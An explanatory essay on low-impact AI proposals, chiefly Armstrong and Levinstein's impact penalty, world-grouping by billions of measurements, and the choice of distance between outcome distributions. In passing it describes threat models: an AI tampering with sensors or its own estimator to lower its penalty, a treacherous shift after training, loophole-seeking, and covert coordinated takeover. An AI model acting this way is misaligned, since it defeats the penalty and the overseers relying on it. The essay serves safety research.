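# Comparing outcome distributions rather than single world states in low-impact AI proposals

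## Why a low-impact AI cannot be judged by comparing single worlds

A low-impact AI is a proposed AI that pursues whatever goal its designers set while changing the rest of the world as little as it can. The idea comes from AI safety research and responds to the worry that a very capable system could do great harm while pursuing a simple goal. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives examples. An AI told to make paperclips could take control of the Earth's resources to make more of them. A spam filter could shut down the internet so that no spam arrives. An AI told to cure one person's cancer could kill the patient, because the cancer cells would die too.

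Designers could write the missing conditions into the goal, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone and not making people less happy or less free. But the list has to grow with the system's power, and a single omission may be enough for disaster. According to *Low impact*, an entry by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, any such list depends on human judgements about what is bad and important, which have no short description. "Have fewer side effects" might have one. If it does, designers could add that instruction when telling a machine to paint every car pink, and it would count against using self-replicating paint even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

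Most of the early attempts to make this precise came from Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, who published his drafts on the discussion forum LessWrong. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), he set out several candidate definitions and asked readers for help with the mathematics. He followed it with *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (February 2013), which worked through a thought experiment, and *Reduced impact AI* (November 2013), which discussed how to get useful output from such a system. In *Reduced impact in practice* (2014), he suggested using a harmless program as a benchmark for how much trace an AI may leave on the future. His paper with Benjamin Levinstein, a colleague at the institute, brought these ideas together. It is dated 2015 and was posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2017.

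### The formula and the ceiling on the goal

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall score as

U = u − μR.

Here u is an ordinary utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it meets the active goal, such as by the number of paperclips made. R is the impact penalty, which is subtracted from that score for changing the world, and μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the goal. Nothing in R refers to paperclips or cancer, so the same penalty could in principle be used with any u.

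The function u needs an upper bound. If an AI earned one point for every paperclip without limit, then whatever the penalty for dismantling a planet, some number of paperclips would outweigh it, and a powerful enough AI might be able to make that many. Suppose instead that u runs from 0 to 1. *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives a roughly similar example, in which utility rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat. An AI that does nothing scores 0 on the goal and, ideally, 0 on the penalty, so U = 0. Any plan with μR above 1 has a negative total, however many paperclips it yields, so the AI would do better to stay idle.

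Armstrong and Levinstein add that performance close to the ceiling should be fairly easy to reach, because a ceiling does not remove every incentive to go further. An AI that has made its paperclips by ordinary means may be only 99.9% sure that it has counted them correctly, and it could become more certain by commandeering more resources to check. But it could gain at most 0.001 of a point by doing so, and even a modest penalty outweighs that. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* compares three options. Doing nothing gives u = 0 and R = 0. Building a paperclip or two gives a u close to 1 with R close to 0. Optimising the whole universe gives a u very slightly closer to 1 with, Armstrong hopes, a very high R. The design works if the AI chooses to build a paperclip or two.

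All of this assumes that R is small for the modest plan and large for the drastic one. The AI does nothing if μ is too large and ignores the penalty if μ is too small. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a huge μ and lowering it until the AI begins to act, but they distrust this procedure because a million harmless reductions could be followed by one that leads directly to dangerous behaviour. Designers could still hope to correct a badly chosen μ. A badly defined R is worse because, as shown below, no value of μ helps under some definitions of R.

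### A world in which the signal never arrived

Measuring an AI's impact requires a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never turned on, assuming that an AI that stays off has very little impact.

The designers intend to switch the AI on, but if it is certain to run, the world in which it did not run has probability zero, and a forecast conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined in ordinary probability theory. So they add a small element of chance. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The switch event X is the passage of the signal, after which the AI runs. In the rare case ¬X ("not X"), the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The AI's effects are measured against a baseline, which is the world given ¬X.

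The designers can make the chance of a blockage as small as they like. A forecast conditional on ¬X describes what would follow if the signal failed, and it can be the same whether the probability of failure is one in a hundred or one in a billion. The designers lose almost nothing by including the gas, and it gives the AI a well-defined physical question to answer.

A blocked signal is a small physical event that could actually happen, and everything up to that moment is the same whether or not the signal gets through. The alternative is to have a running AI imagine a universe where it was never turned on, despite overwhelming evidence that it is running. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* warns that this is "asking for trouble". The AI would have to suppose, for example, that its designers changed their minds or that the laboratory lost its funding. Each supposition would change the world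 in other ways, and the AI could pick a convenient one. Armstrong tried several versions of the blocked signal. In 2012, one AI wrote the source code for a second, and a chance event on the wire might erase the code on its way. In February 2013, a random process decided, at even odds, whether the second AI received its code. By *Reduced impact AI*, the switch event was something like an electron travelling down a slightly noisy wire.

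Armstrong and Levinstein mention some problems with this device. If the signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so the "world without the AI" would contain the AI a few minutes later. People might also react to the news that the AI was running, so they put the machine in a sealed box that hides from onlookers whether the AI is on. Any visible difference between the two cases should then come from the AI's decisions. They do not rely on the box to contain the AI. For simplicity, they also condition on X in the ordinary statistical way, but they allow that a notion of what X causes might work better.

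### Exact worlds never match

Once a baseline is set, an obvious way to measure the AI's impact is to compare each possible world's probability given X with its probability given ¬X, where each world w is described down to the last particle. If the AI has little impact, one might expect the two probabilities to be close for most worlds.

Let X be the event that the AI is switched on. A complete description of a world w includes whether the AI is running. If it is running in w, then P(w|¬X) = 0, and if it is not, then P(w|X) = 0. Every world that is possible in one case is therefore impossible in the other. If we add up the differences |P(w|X) − P(w|¬X)| over all worlds, those with the running AI contribute 1 and those without it contribute 1, so the sum is always 2, the highest value it can take. An AI that bends one piece of wire into a paperclip gets the same score as an AI that turns the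 planet into a factory.

The remedy is coarse-graining, which treats worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen set of measurements, such as the output of a stock exchange or the air pressure in a city. A world with the AI and a world without it can then count as the same, and both can have a positive probability. Choosing the measurements is a separate, large problem.

Coarse-graining does not fully solve the problem. It can leave out differences that nobody cares about, such as the positions of atoms in the sun. *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives the example that these positions would be different within eight minutes if the plant in Armstrong's back garden had been of another species. But physical processes such as the weather are chaotic, so a tiny difference in starting conditions can also grow into a difference that people care about. Switching on a computer moves some electrons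 and warms some air, which over time can change which storms form and where hurricanes land. A description coarse enough to ignore hurricanes would also ignore much else that a low-impact AI ought to leave alone.

### A penalty at its maximum for every act

Arbital shows how chaos defeats what may be the most natural definition of impact. Assume, for the sake of argument, a good measure of distance between any two outcomes, one that behaves sensibly whether the AI models the world as atoms, as quarks or as pieces on a chessboard. Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing and πₖ any other policy the AI might follow, and write (o|π) for the outcome of a policy. The penalty for πₖ is then proportional to

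E[‖(o|π₀) − (o|πₖ)‖],

where the double bars stand for distance and E for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. In words: take an outcome with the policy and an outcome without it, measure how far apart they are, and average over the possibilities. This is a single-world comparison, because the distance is always between one world and one other world, even if an average comes afterwards. (Its baseline, an AI that does nothing, differs a little from an AI that never came on, but the difficulty is the same for both.)

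In a chaotic world, if the AI paints one car, the air it disturbs eventually rearranges the atmosphere, and the distance from the do-nothing outcome grows to about D, the greatest distance there can be between two possible atmospheres. The distance is also about D if the AI paints a thousand cars or deliberately raises a hurricane over a city. Each policy scores u − μD, where u is its utility and μ is the weight of the penalty. Since μD is the same for all of these policies, it does not affect which scores highest, and the AI chooses exactly as it would with no penalty. Raising μ does not help, because it only subtracts a larger constant from every option.

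In practice, a hurricane over a city would still add to the penalty because it also flattens buildings, which do not move far when someone paints a car. But the penalty no longer gives the AI any reason to leave the weather alone. Arbital describes the resulting reasoning roughly this way. The air molecules were all going to end up somewhere else anyway, so they may as well end up somewhere useful. The longer the period over which the AI counts its effects, the more of the world chaotic divergence will have reached.

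A cruder penalty, which counts how many things an act affects, fails even without chaos. Moving a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms at the far side of the galaxy. Every act therefore affects everything its influence can reach, so all acts get the same count.

This failure is more than a technical nuisance because it might not appear until after training. During training, an AI may have a simple model of its surroundings, in which most acts affect only a few things. The penalty would then differ between plans, and testers would see the system choose modest ones. Later, the same system might learn a more accurate model of physics, in which every act affects everything. The penalty would no longer distinguish between plans, and the modest behaviour would stop, quite possibly after the AI had become too capable for anyone to shut down. Arbital calls such a shift a treacherous context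 change.

### Estimate first, subtract afterwards

Armstrong had identified a way around this problem in 2012. His penalty contained the expression |P(W|X) − P(W|¬X)|, in slightly different notation, where W is a group of similar worlds. *The mathematics of reduced impact* specifies that the AI should first estimate the probability of W given X, then given ¬X, and only then subtract one from the other. Chaos would mislead an AI that tried to estimate the difference directly. It might have no idea where a hurricane would strike in either case, yet be quite sure that the two locations would differ, and so conclude that the difference was large.

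An example with invented numbers shows how much the order matters. Suppose a hurricane will strike exactly one of ten places this season. The AI cannot tell which, and each place has a 1 in 10 chance whether the AI is on or off. Suppose also that enough time has passed for chaotic divergence that where the hurricane lands with the AI on gives no clue to where it would have landed with the AI off.

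In a single-world comparison, we draw one world with the AI and, independently, one without it. The hurricane strikes the same place in both with probability 1/10, so the two worlds differ 9 times in 10. A penalty based on that figure treats the AI as having almost certainly redirected a hurricane.

The distribution comparison forecasts outcomes separately given X and given ¬X, then measures the gap between the two forecasts. Each place has a chance of 0.1 in both forecasts, so the gap is 0 for every place and the penalty is 0.

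The third place can be scored 1 if the hurricane strikes it and 0 if it doesn't. With probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the hurricane strikes the place only in the world with the AI, a difference of +1. With the same probability, it strikes the place only in the world without the AI, a difference of −1. These differences average to 0. But any measure of distance must drop the minus signs before averaging, which gives 0.18. Over ten places the total is 1.8, because the worlds disagree with probability 0.9 and each disagreement adds 2. Estimating the chance of a strike in each world before comparing the worlds lets the positive and negative differences cancel, because the AI has no reason to expect one more than the other.

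A measure that returned 0 for everything would also be useless, so the example needs AIs that do change the probabilities. A second AI gives the hurricane a 0.55 chance of hitting the third place and a 0.05 chance of hitting each of the other nine. A third AI steers it to the third place with certainty.

| What the AI does | Chance that two single worlds differ | Largest gap between the forecasts for any one place |
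|---|---|---|
| Disturbs the air by accident | 0.9 | 0 |
| Makes the third place likelier (0.55) | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Steers the hurricane to the third place | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The middle column stays the same because, wherever the AI sends the hurricane, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it would have gone there without the AI. This is true even of the most careful sabotage imaginable, and is a smaller example of the same flat penalty. The right-hand column rises with the degree of control, which is much closer to what people mean when they hold someone responsible for a disaster.

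Armstrong and Levinstein make the same point with an example about a very close election. On polling day the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because there were apricots and not biscuits. Alice wins by that vote. The apricots had a large effect by any ordinary standard, but Armstrong and Levinstein want it to count as low impact because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election. Instead of asking what the AI changed, they ask "what sorts of changes can be predicted ex ante if X is true?", where X means that the AI is turned on and *ex ante* means in advance. If Alice's chances that morning were even with the AI on, and would have been even with it off, the forecasts agree and the breakfast incurs no penalty.

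The example depends on the AI not knowing how breakfast would affect the vote. If it had worked out from studying the voter that apricots would lead to a vote for Alice, and served them for that reason, Alice's chances given X would have been well above her chances given ¬X. That difference would have counted as impact, even though the breakfast and the vote could be the same in every detail. Impact in this sense depends partly on what the AI can predict, as *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* acknowledges.

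In that post's thought experiment, an AI builds a paperclip inside a box, a bomb destroys the contents after an hour, and a cloud of chaotically moving gas surrounds the box. The penalty, R, compares forecasts only for the period after the explosion. By then the paperclip's existence will have altered the motion of the gas, and through the gas much else. Armstrong claims that nobody could use this information to predict anything, and he explicitly assumes that the AI "can't unravel chaos". If that assumption holds exactly, the penalty for the paperclip is exactly zero. If the AI forecasts somewhat better than its designers thought, it will detect a small expected difference, R will rise a little above zero, and doing nothing will become relatively more attractive, which Armstrong counts as a safety feature.

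## Grouping worlds by billions of measurements

Comparing distributions requires groups of worlds broad enough to be possible both with and without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein form these groups using an enormous list of measurements. They call the method "twenty billion questions", after the parlour game in which players identify an object by asking up to twenty questions.

### From a list of variables to a cell

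The designers begin by choosing variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think a superintelligent AI would require millions of variables, if not billions. An earlier list in *The mathematics of reduced impact* includes the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, the price of circus tickets, the amount of pesticide used on strawberries and the number of funny cat pictures viewed each minute. Few of these matter much in themselves. The designers want a list so broad that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing something on it.

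Continuous variables need to be divided into bins. Air pressure can take any value within a range, so two worlds would almost never have exactly the same pressure. The designers could divide the range into steps of one hectopascal, about a thousandth of normal air pressure, and record only which step the reading falls in. They would also have to specify when the reading applies, such as noon on a given day.

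The values that a world w gives to all the variables form a list, the world vector V_w. Two worlds v and w are equivalent when their lists match:

v ≅ w if and only if V_v = V_w.

A cell is a group of worlds that have the same value for every measurement on the list, and every possible world belongs to exactly one cell. Worlds in the same cell may differ in anything not on the list, including whether the AI is running.

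P(V_w|X) is the probability that the world falls in w's cell if the AI is turned on, and P(V_w|¬X) is the probability of that if the AI stays off. Grouping worlds into cells makes it meaningful to compare the two, because both can be above zero as long as the measured values can occur in both cases. A low-impact AI should keep the two probabilities close for every cell, and a further formula combines the differences into the impact penalty R.

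Worlds must match on every measurement to share a cell. Armstrong explained why he wanted this in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, with a joke about a guard who reports that no camera shows an intruder, except for camera 5, which is broken. If two worlds agree on share prices, air pressure and London's sewage but differ in the amount of metal in the upper atmosphere, he wanted them to count as no more alike than two worlds that differ on everything. Otherwise a million normal readings could outweigh the one that mattered.

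Matching whole lists also captures how variables move together. Suppose two stock exchanges each have an even chance of rising on a given day, independently of each other. There are four cells (both rise, both fall, and two mixed cases), each with a probability of 0.25. An AI that secretly takes over trading might make the exchanges always move together. Each would still rise half the time, so checking either one alone would not reveal the change. But the probabilities of "both rise" and "both fall" would increase to 0.5 each, and those of the mixed cells would drop to 0.

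### Why the number of cells explodes

Each new variable multiplies the number of cells by the number of its bins, so n variables with k bins each give up to kⁿ cells. Ten variables with ten bins each give up to ten billion cells. With only two bins each, 266 variables can give more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰), and for a billion variables the maximum number of cells is about 300 million digits long.

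Armstrong and Levinstein welcome this growth because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once. They picture the variables as the walls of a box in a space with a huge number of dimensions. The world without the AI is a point inside the box, and the AI may move only within the walls. They hope that everything inside the box is safe, and they expect that harmful plans that stay inside it will rapidly become harder for the AI to find as the list of variables grows.

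Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a cell has a probability of 0.4 whether the AI is on or off, so it shows no gap. A new yes-or-no variable splits the cell in two. With the AI off, each half has a probability of 0.2, but with the AI on, the halves have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Two gaps of 0.1 appear where there were none. If the penalty adds up the gaps over all cells, as in Armstrong's 2012 version, splitting a cell can raise the total or leave it alone but can never lower it. No plan looks more innocent because the designers asked another question. (A penalty based only on the largest single gap lacks this property.)

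The list would not hold back an AI that already controlled the world, because the AI could set the variables to whatever values it liked. Armstrong and Levinstein say the list is meant to catch the AI before it starts making sweeping changes.

### Measurements that nobody takes

The billion variables serve only to sort possible worlds into cells, and the AI then makes its best estimate of R, so nobody has to install a billion instruments. For example, a forecaster without a barometer in Dhaka can still judge that high pressure there next month is equally likely with the AI on or off.

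The definitions can be rough too. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest defining the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers as whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing. The definition would no longer pick out share prices, but it would still sort worlds in the same way whether or not the AI was on. An AI that got rid of the exchange would make a blank wire much more likely, which would show up as a difference between the worlds with the AI on and those with it off. Each term only has to be one of very many things that a harmful plan would disturb, whereas designers who try to write human values into an AI have to get every term right because the AI will act on the definition.

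### Variables too close to the switch

Some variables would make the whole list useless for measuring impact. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of the AI's own electricity consumption. The AI draws power given X and none given ¬X, so if the bins are fine enough to tell these apart, no cell is possible in both cases. The gaps then add up to 2 whatever the AI does and whatever the other variables are, as they did when the designers compared exact worlds.

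The designers can include the county's total electricity consumption as a measurement if the AI's share is likely to be small compared with the ordinary variation in demand. Suppose the county's demand at a given hour follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20 megawatts, and the AI draws 0.1 megawatts. Switching on the AI shifts the curve by 0.1 megawatts, which changes the probability of any range of readings by at most about 0.002. If the AI drew 100 megawatts, the two curves would barely overlap, and the designers would have to drop this measurement as well.

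Small traces also add up. A coin's slight bias is hard to detect in ten tosses but clear after a million. Similarly, if 160,000 of the billion variables each behaved like the county's electricity, varied independently and moved by the same small amount, some set of combined readings would be about 68 percentage points more likely with the AI on than with it off. Designers would therefore have to worry about the combined effect of harmless traces across the whole list, as well as the trace in each variable. This problem arises only for traces that the AI can predict, because if chaos makes the direction of a change unpredictable, there is no consistent shift to accumulate.

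### What makes a good variable

Armstrong wrote in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact* that he wanted a lot of different measurements. Small variations should affect them chaotically, so that the AI cannot predict the result, but large variations should affect them somewhat predictably. The measurements should also be likely to register misbehaviour by the AI. He called this "a tall order", though he did not think it would be that hard to reach the point where the measurements made things safer. He mainly worried that there might not be enough good measurements to cover every way of misbehaving.

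Air pressure in Dhaka is a suitable measurement. The AI cannot predict how the warm air from a computer will change it, so the two forecasts agree, but they would differ if the AI rebuilt the atmosphere. Io's rotation is an odd choice because it has little chaos in it. Jupiter's gravity keeps the moon turning once per orbit. Including it does no harm, since small events on Earth don't change either forecast, but it would detect only an AI capable of engineering on the scale of moons.

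A share index is a harder case. Most small events affect it unpredictably, as they do the weather. If a trader misses a train and places an order late, nobody can say whether that will raise or lower the index next month. If an AI seized the world's factories, the index would plainly move. But a small event can also have a large and predictable effect if it is news. In Armstrong's example, a company that makes safe AI is about to sell its shares to the public, and the results of its first test are about to come out. The AI may be able to predict how a successful test will affect the index. The forecasts then differ although the AI has done nothing wrong, and Armstrong expected it to avoid the penalty by outputting nothing, which is safe but useless.

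He suggested that the index's volatility, or how much it moves, might be harder to predict than its level. In ordinary markets, volatility is usually easier to predict. The direction of the next price change is close to unpredictable, but its size is more predictable because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days and traders know that scheduled announcements can bring large moves. The results of an AI test are an announcement of this kind. Suppose the index would move by 1% without the results and by 3% with them, with up and down equally likely in both cases. If the designers record the level coarsely, noting only whether the index rose or fell, there is no gap because the chances are even with or without the results. Recording whether it moved by more than 2% gives the largest possible gap, even though the test is harmless, because the answer is certainly no without the results and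 certainly yes with them.

So a variable can meet both demands only as long as small events affect it through chaotic processes, but people's reactions to news are often predictable. In his post, Armstrong sets aside the long-term social effects of a successful low-impact AI. He suggests that designers might commit to running a million different experiments so that no single run would make much difference, but acknowledges that the problem is acute for the first runs.

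### Two ways to group worlds badly

According to *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a grouping can err by merging worlds that people would find very different or by separating worlds that people consider virtually identical.

Merging worlds hides some effects, because changes the AI makes within a cell add nothing to the penalty. Armstrong admits in the post that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while GDP and the number of cat pictures stayed about the same. Designers might also merge worlds on purpose to exclude some effects from the penalty. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a grouping that counts only the world outside a sealed box over the next hour. The AI writes its answer in a register inside the box. After half an hour the operators destroy everything else in the box, and after the full hour they read the answer. Whatever people then do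 with it does not count towards the penalty. Christiano thought this kind of target was comparatively easy to specify, but he was more doubtful about Armstrong's aim of a generally useful measure. Christiano's version does nothing to make the answer itself safe.

Separating worlds gives weight to trivial differences. Another reader proposed working out the idea in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which the squares of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. An AI would control a five-by-five patch, and the designers would run the simulation with and without the AI and count the squares that differed. Armstrong replied that this might work in theory but could be too chaotic to be much use in practice. Trivial differences matter less when the AI compares forecasts, because only those it can predict add to the penalty.

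Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI realises that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance, and can estimate how far the planets' orbits will have shifted within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial compared with that shift if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Naiff and Goel conclude that designers cannot simply use natural large-scale objects, such as planets and mountains, as their variables, and must specify what matters to people. If Armstrong's own list of variables included the planets' positions in a billion years, the forecasts with the AI on and off might not overlap at all, and the penalty could reach its maximum before the AI had harmed anyone.

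Arbital considers replacing the chosen list with a general measure of distance over whatever variables the AI's own model contains. But a distance that weighted all matter equally would have the problem shown in the orbit example.

### Sensors, definitions and the AI's own estimates

Several readers of *The mathematics of reduced impact* doubted that designers could make the AI care about the variables themselves. One distinguished the concentration of iron in the atmosphere from a sensor's reading of it and from the AI's estimate of it. This reader argued that designers who could make an AI care about the iron itself would already have solved much of the problem of making it care about what people want. Armstrong disagreed. He thought he could define iron in a few weeks, starting from standard quantum mechanics, and that "Earth's atmosphere" would also need a definition of position. He considered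 both much easier to define than love, and thought an imperfect definition would do if it picked out something in the atmosphere that a badly behaved AI might change.

Another reader replied that a variable in a program is linked to iron atoms only through sensors, and that the AI could tamper with the sensors or alter itself to believe the right value. Armstrong conceded that the method probably fails if the AI lacks a decent picture of the world, but he pointed out that designers would have to define only physics and position, not human beings or their values. That is a good answer to the claim that the two tasks are equally hard, but it does not explain how to connect the definition to the AI's model, which may contain nothing that corresponds to iron. A comment under a later essay, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, gives the example of people who believe in ghosts. Their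 model of the world includes variables for ghosts, and they can care how happy the ghosts are, although those variables correspond to nothing real.

The Shanghai wire has a similar weakness. It saves the designers from defining a stock exchange, but the AI could tamper with the wire. In his 2012 post, Armstrong considers an AI that controls how GDP figures reach it. He recommends estimating each quantity in more varied ways, or giving the AI a good enough understanding for its beliefs to really be about the world.

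An AI that tampered with its own estimates could defeat the whole list at once. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI calculates R with its own probability estimator, which it might modify. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were at least as committed. They want designers to define the estimator abstractly and not as "the output of that box over there", because an AI can always modify a box. Even then, a sloppy definition might let the AI change R by changing how it prepares the estimator's inputs. Naiff and Goel assume that the AI does not manipulate its own estimates, and treat the danger as part of the general problem of systems that tamper with their own rewards.

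### Whether more questions leave fewer loopholes

Armstrong was sure he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but he would not know where to start with a few million constraints on natural and artificial processes across the Earth, nearby space and the internet. A reader answered with the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious faults. The reader argued that not knowing where to look for exceptions is no point in a design's favour. Armstrong granted this but maintained that the absence of an obvious flaw must count for something. He also relied on the bounded goal, which leaves the AI little to gain by taking over.

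Another reader invoked Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone tries to score well on it. Armstrong replied that this happens mainly because the measure is so much shorter than the thing it stands for. He said designers could use more measurements than there are bits in the AI's source code, though this guaranteed nothing. The extra measurements would help only if they were hard to subvert together. A single trick may subvert a billion measurements if they all reach the AI through the same network, or if the AI infers them all from the same mistaken model.

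Armstrong suggested testing the design on toy problems, to see whether an AI with plenty of resources could find a way round it. The reader who had quoted Hoare preferred to imagine a test with people, in which one group builds the network of constraints and someone three standard deviations more intelligent looks for a way through. The reader guessed that each attempt would have about a 1% chance of success, and expected a success within a year if an attempt took a few days and the group never revised its constraints. Armstrong said he did not know what to expect, but that the loophole-seeker would probably do much better if partial success were possible. At 1% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. An AI that could test its plans in its own model of the world would not need several days for each attempt.

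## Measuring the gap between the two forecasts

Once designers have grouped worlds into cells, the AI has two forecasts, each of which gives every cell a probability. The differences between them still have to become a single number, R. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest taking the largest difference for any one cell:

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|.

Mathematicians call this the maximum norm. The paper offers it as a formula that "could work" and adds that softer versions might also work. The choice matters because some measures give a transformed world a score near zero, while others give harmless traces a score near the maximum. The paper has no worked examples, so the figures below are illustrative. Each measurement is a yes/no question. With the AI off, yes and no are equally likely, and each answer is independent of the others.

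### The largest gap for any one cell

Suppose the AI raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 90% on every question. With one question, the largest gap, R, is 0.4. With three, the probability of "yes, yes, yes" rises from 0.5³ = 0.125 to 0.9³ = 0.729, so R is 0.604. R then falls as the list grows. It is 0.35 with ten questions and about 0.00003 with 100, because the probability of all "yes" answers is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, with the AI on and far smaller with it off. With 1,000 questions, R is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

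The AI is changing more of the world at each step. With 100 questions, there would be about 50 yes answers with the AI off and about 90 with it on, so anyone who counted them could tell whether the AI was on. But the gap for a cell can't exceed the larger of its two probabilities, and on a long list of unpredictable measurements every cell is very improbable in both forecasts. Adding even an irrelevant coin toss to the list splits each cell into equal halves, which halves R. Armstrong wanted measurements that small events affect chaotically, but under this formula each one added lowers the AI's penalty.

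The maximum norm does detect a future concentrated in a few cells. If the AI fixed all 1,000 answers, R would be almost 1. This is somewhat useful because Armstrong and Levinstein expect a powerful unconstrained AI to leave a highly optimised future. If it dismantled the planet, for example, there would be little uncertainty about sewage or share prices. But a war, or a seizure of power whose consequences the AI cannot foresee, could change nearly everything and still leave the probability spread over a huge number of cells.

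Raising μ does not fix this. It would have to be around 10⁴⁶ before the penalty for pushing 1,000 answers to 90% became noticeable. A plan that leaves every answer at 50%, apart from a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that all of them come out "yes", has an R of 10⁻⁴⁰, more than 500,000 times that of the first plan. The AI would therefore receive a far larger penalty for a risk that will practically never materialise than for a nearly certain transformation of everything on the list.

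The ℓₚ norms are softer versions of the maximum norm. They raise each gap to a power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. As *ℓₚ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) explains, p = 1 measures the total deviation even if it consists of many tiny pieces, while p = ∞ measures only the largest. An intermediate p helps little. With p = 2, the 100 questions give about 0.00005, hardly more than the maximum norm. As more such questions are added, the value shrinks towards zero for any p above 1, but not for the plain sum (p = 1).

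### Total variation and the build-up of harmless traces

Armstrong used the plain sum in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Half of that sum is the total variation distance, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts assign to the same event. An event can include any number of cells. The event "at least 74 yes answers out of 100" includes an enormous number, and its probability rises from about one in a million to almost 1 when the AI raises the probability of each yes to 90%. The total variation distance is therefore above 0.99999, compared with 0.00003 for the maximum norm.

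The total variation distance also determines how well someone who sees all the answers can guess whether the AI was on. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the best possible chance of a correct guess is half the sum of one and the distance (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026, *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*). That chance is 50% at a distance of 0, the same as a coin toss, and 100% at a distance of 1.

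This sensitivity becomes a problem when the list is very long. Suppose an AI that does nothing objectionable shifts the probability of a yes from 50% to 50.001% on each of 20 billion questions. The expected number of yes answers rises by 200,000, while the standard deviation of that number is only about 71,000. The total variation distance is about 0.84, and the guesser would be right 92% of the time. To hold the distance to 0.01, the AI would have to keep each shift below about one in eleven million.

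Avital and colleagues' formula, which is accurate up to a constant factor, shows how such traces add up. For independent questions with nearly even odds, the distance grows with the size of the shift times the square root of the number of questions, until it levels off near 1. The distance also depends on the starting odds. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, compares two sets of equally small shifts. With 10,000 questions, his example gives a distance of 0.63 if each "yes" is impossible without the AI and has a 1 in 10,000 chance with it. If shifts of the same size are centred on 50%, the distance is at most 0.01. Total variation therefore gives much more weight to new kinds of event than to slight changes in the odds of ordinary ones. That seems right if the new event is the appearance of self-replicating machines, but less so if it is an unusual pattern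 of heat from a server room.

This assumes that the questions are independent. If the 20 billion answers always agreed with one another, the distance would be 0.00001, because the list would amount to one question. Real measurements lie at an unknown point between these two cases.

The design can still work with a distance of 0.84, because a bounded goal leaves the AI little to gain from drastic plans. Suppose the AI from the earlier example has made its paperclips by ordinary means and is 99.9% sure of it, so that u = 0.999. Suppose also that this work leaves the traces just described, that staying idle leaves none, and that taking over the world would raise u to 1 and the distance to about 1. The AI then prefers the modest plan to both alternatives for any μ between about 0.006 and 1.2, a wide range. With 200 billion questions, however, the traces alone bring the distance to within 0.000008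 of its maximum. Deterring the takeover would then require a μ of about 130, but the AI prefers to do nothing with any μ above about 1. The additional questions have therefore left no value of μ for which the AI prefers the modest plan to both alternatives.

The AI would also have to estimate this distance. Kontorovich cites a proof that computing it exactly is #P-complete even for independent yes/no questions, which makes it a hard counting problem with no known efficient method. Efficient approximations exist for independent questions and would probably be enough for a penalty, but the distance is harder to estimate when measurements depend on each other in complicated ways.

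### One question at a time

A third option is to compare the two forecasts question by question, rather than cell by cell, and take the largest shift. This gives 0.4 for the AI that pushes answers to 90%, whether there are 100 questions or 1,000, and 0.00001 for the 20 billion traces. Both results look sensible. Kontorovich notes that the largest shift never exceeds the total variation distance, because merging cells cannot increase that distance.

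Measuring the gap by the largest change in any one answer doesn't account for how many answers change. Once the AI has moved one answer by 0.4, it can move all the others by up to 0.4 without increasing the measured gap.

It also misses changes in how the answers depend on each other, as when two stock exchanges start to move in step. Suppose the questions record 100 coin tosses that are independent when the AI is off, and the AI makes all the coins land the same way. Each coin still comes up heads half the time, so every shift is exactly 0. But "all heads" and "all tails" each have a probability of 0.5 with the AI on, and a combined probability of about 10⁻³⁰ with it off, so the joint forecast has changed almost completely. An AI that secretly took control of 100 institutions and coordinated their decisions could leave this kind of pattern.

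Designers could also compare pairs of questions. For 20 billion questions there are about 2 × 10²⁰ pairs, and this check would catch the coins, because two of them would agree every time instead of half the time. But checking pairs can also miss patterns. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and a third is set so that the number of heads is always even. Each coin looks fair and each pair looks independent, but half of the eight possible results never occur, and the total variation distance is 0.5. The same construction works for groups of any size and passes every check on smaller groups. A harmful plan is unlikely to take such a contrived form by accident, but the AI would be looking for plans that the penalty misses.

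### Kullback–Leibler and Bregman divergences

Armstrong and Levinstein also hoped to compare the two distributions without choosing any measurements. The standard tool for comparing distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's two probabilities, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights.

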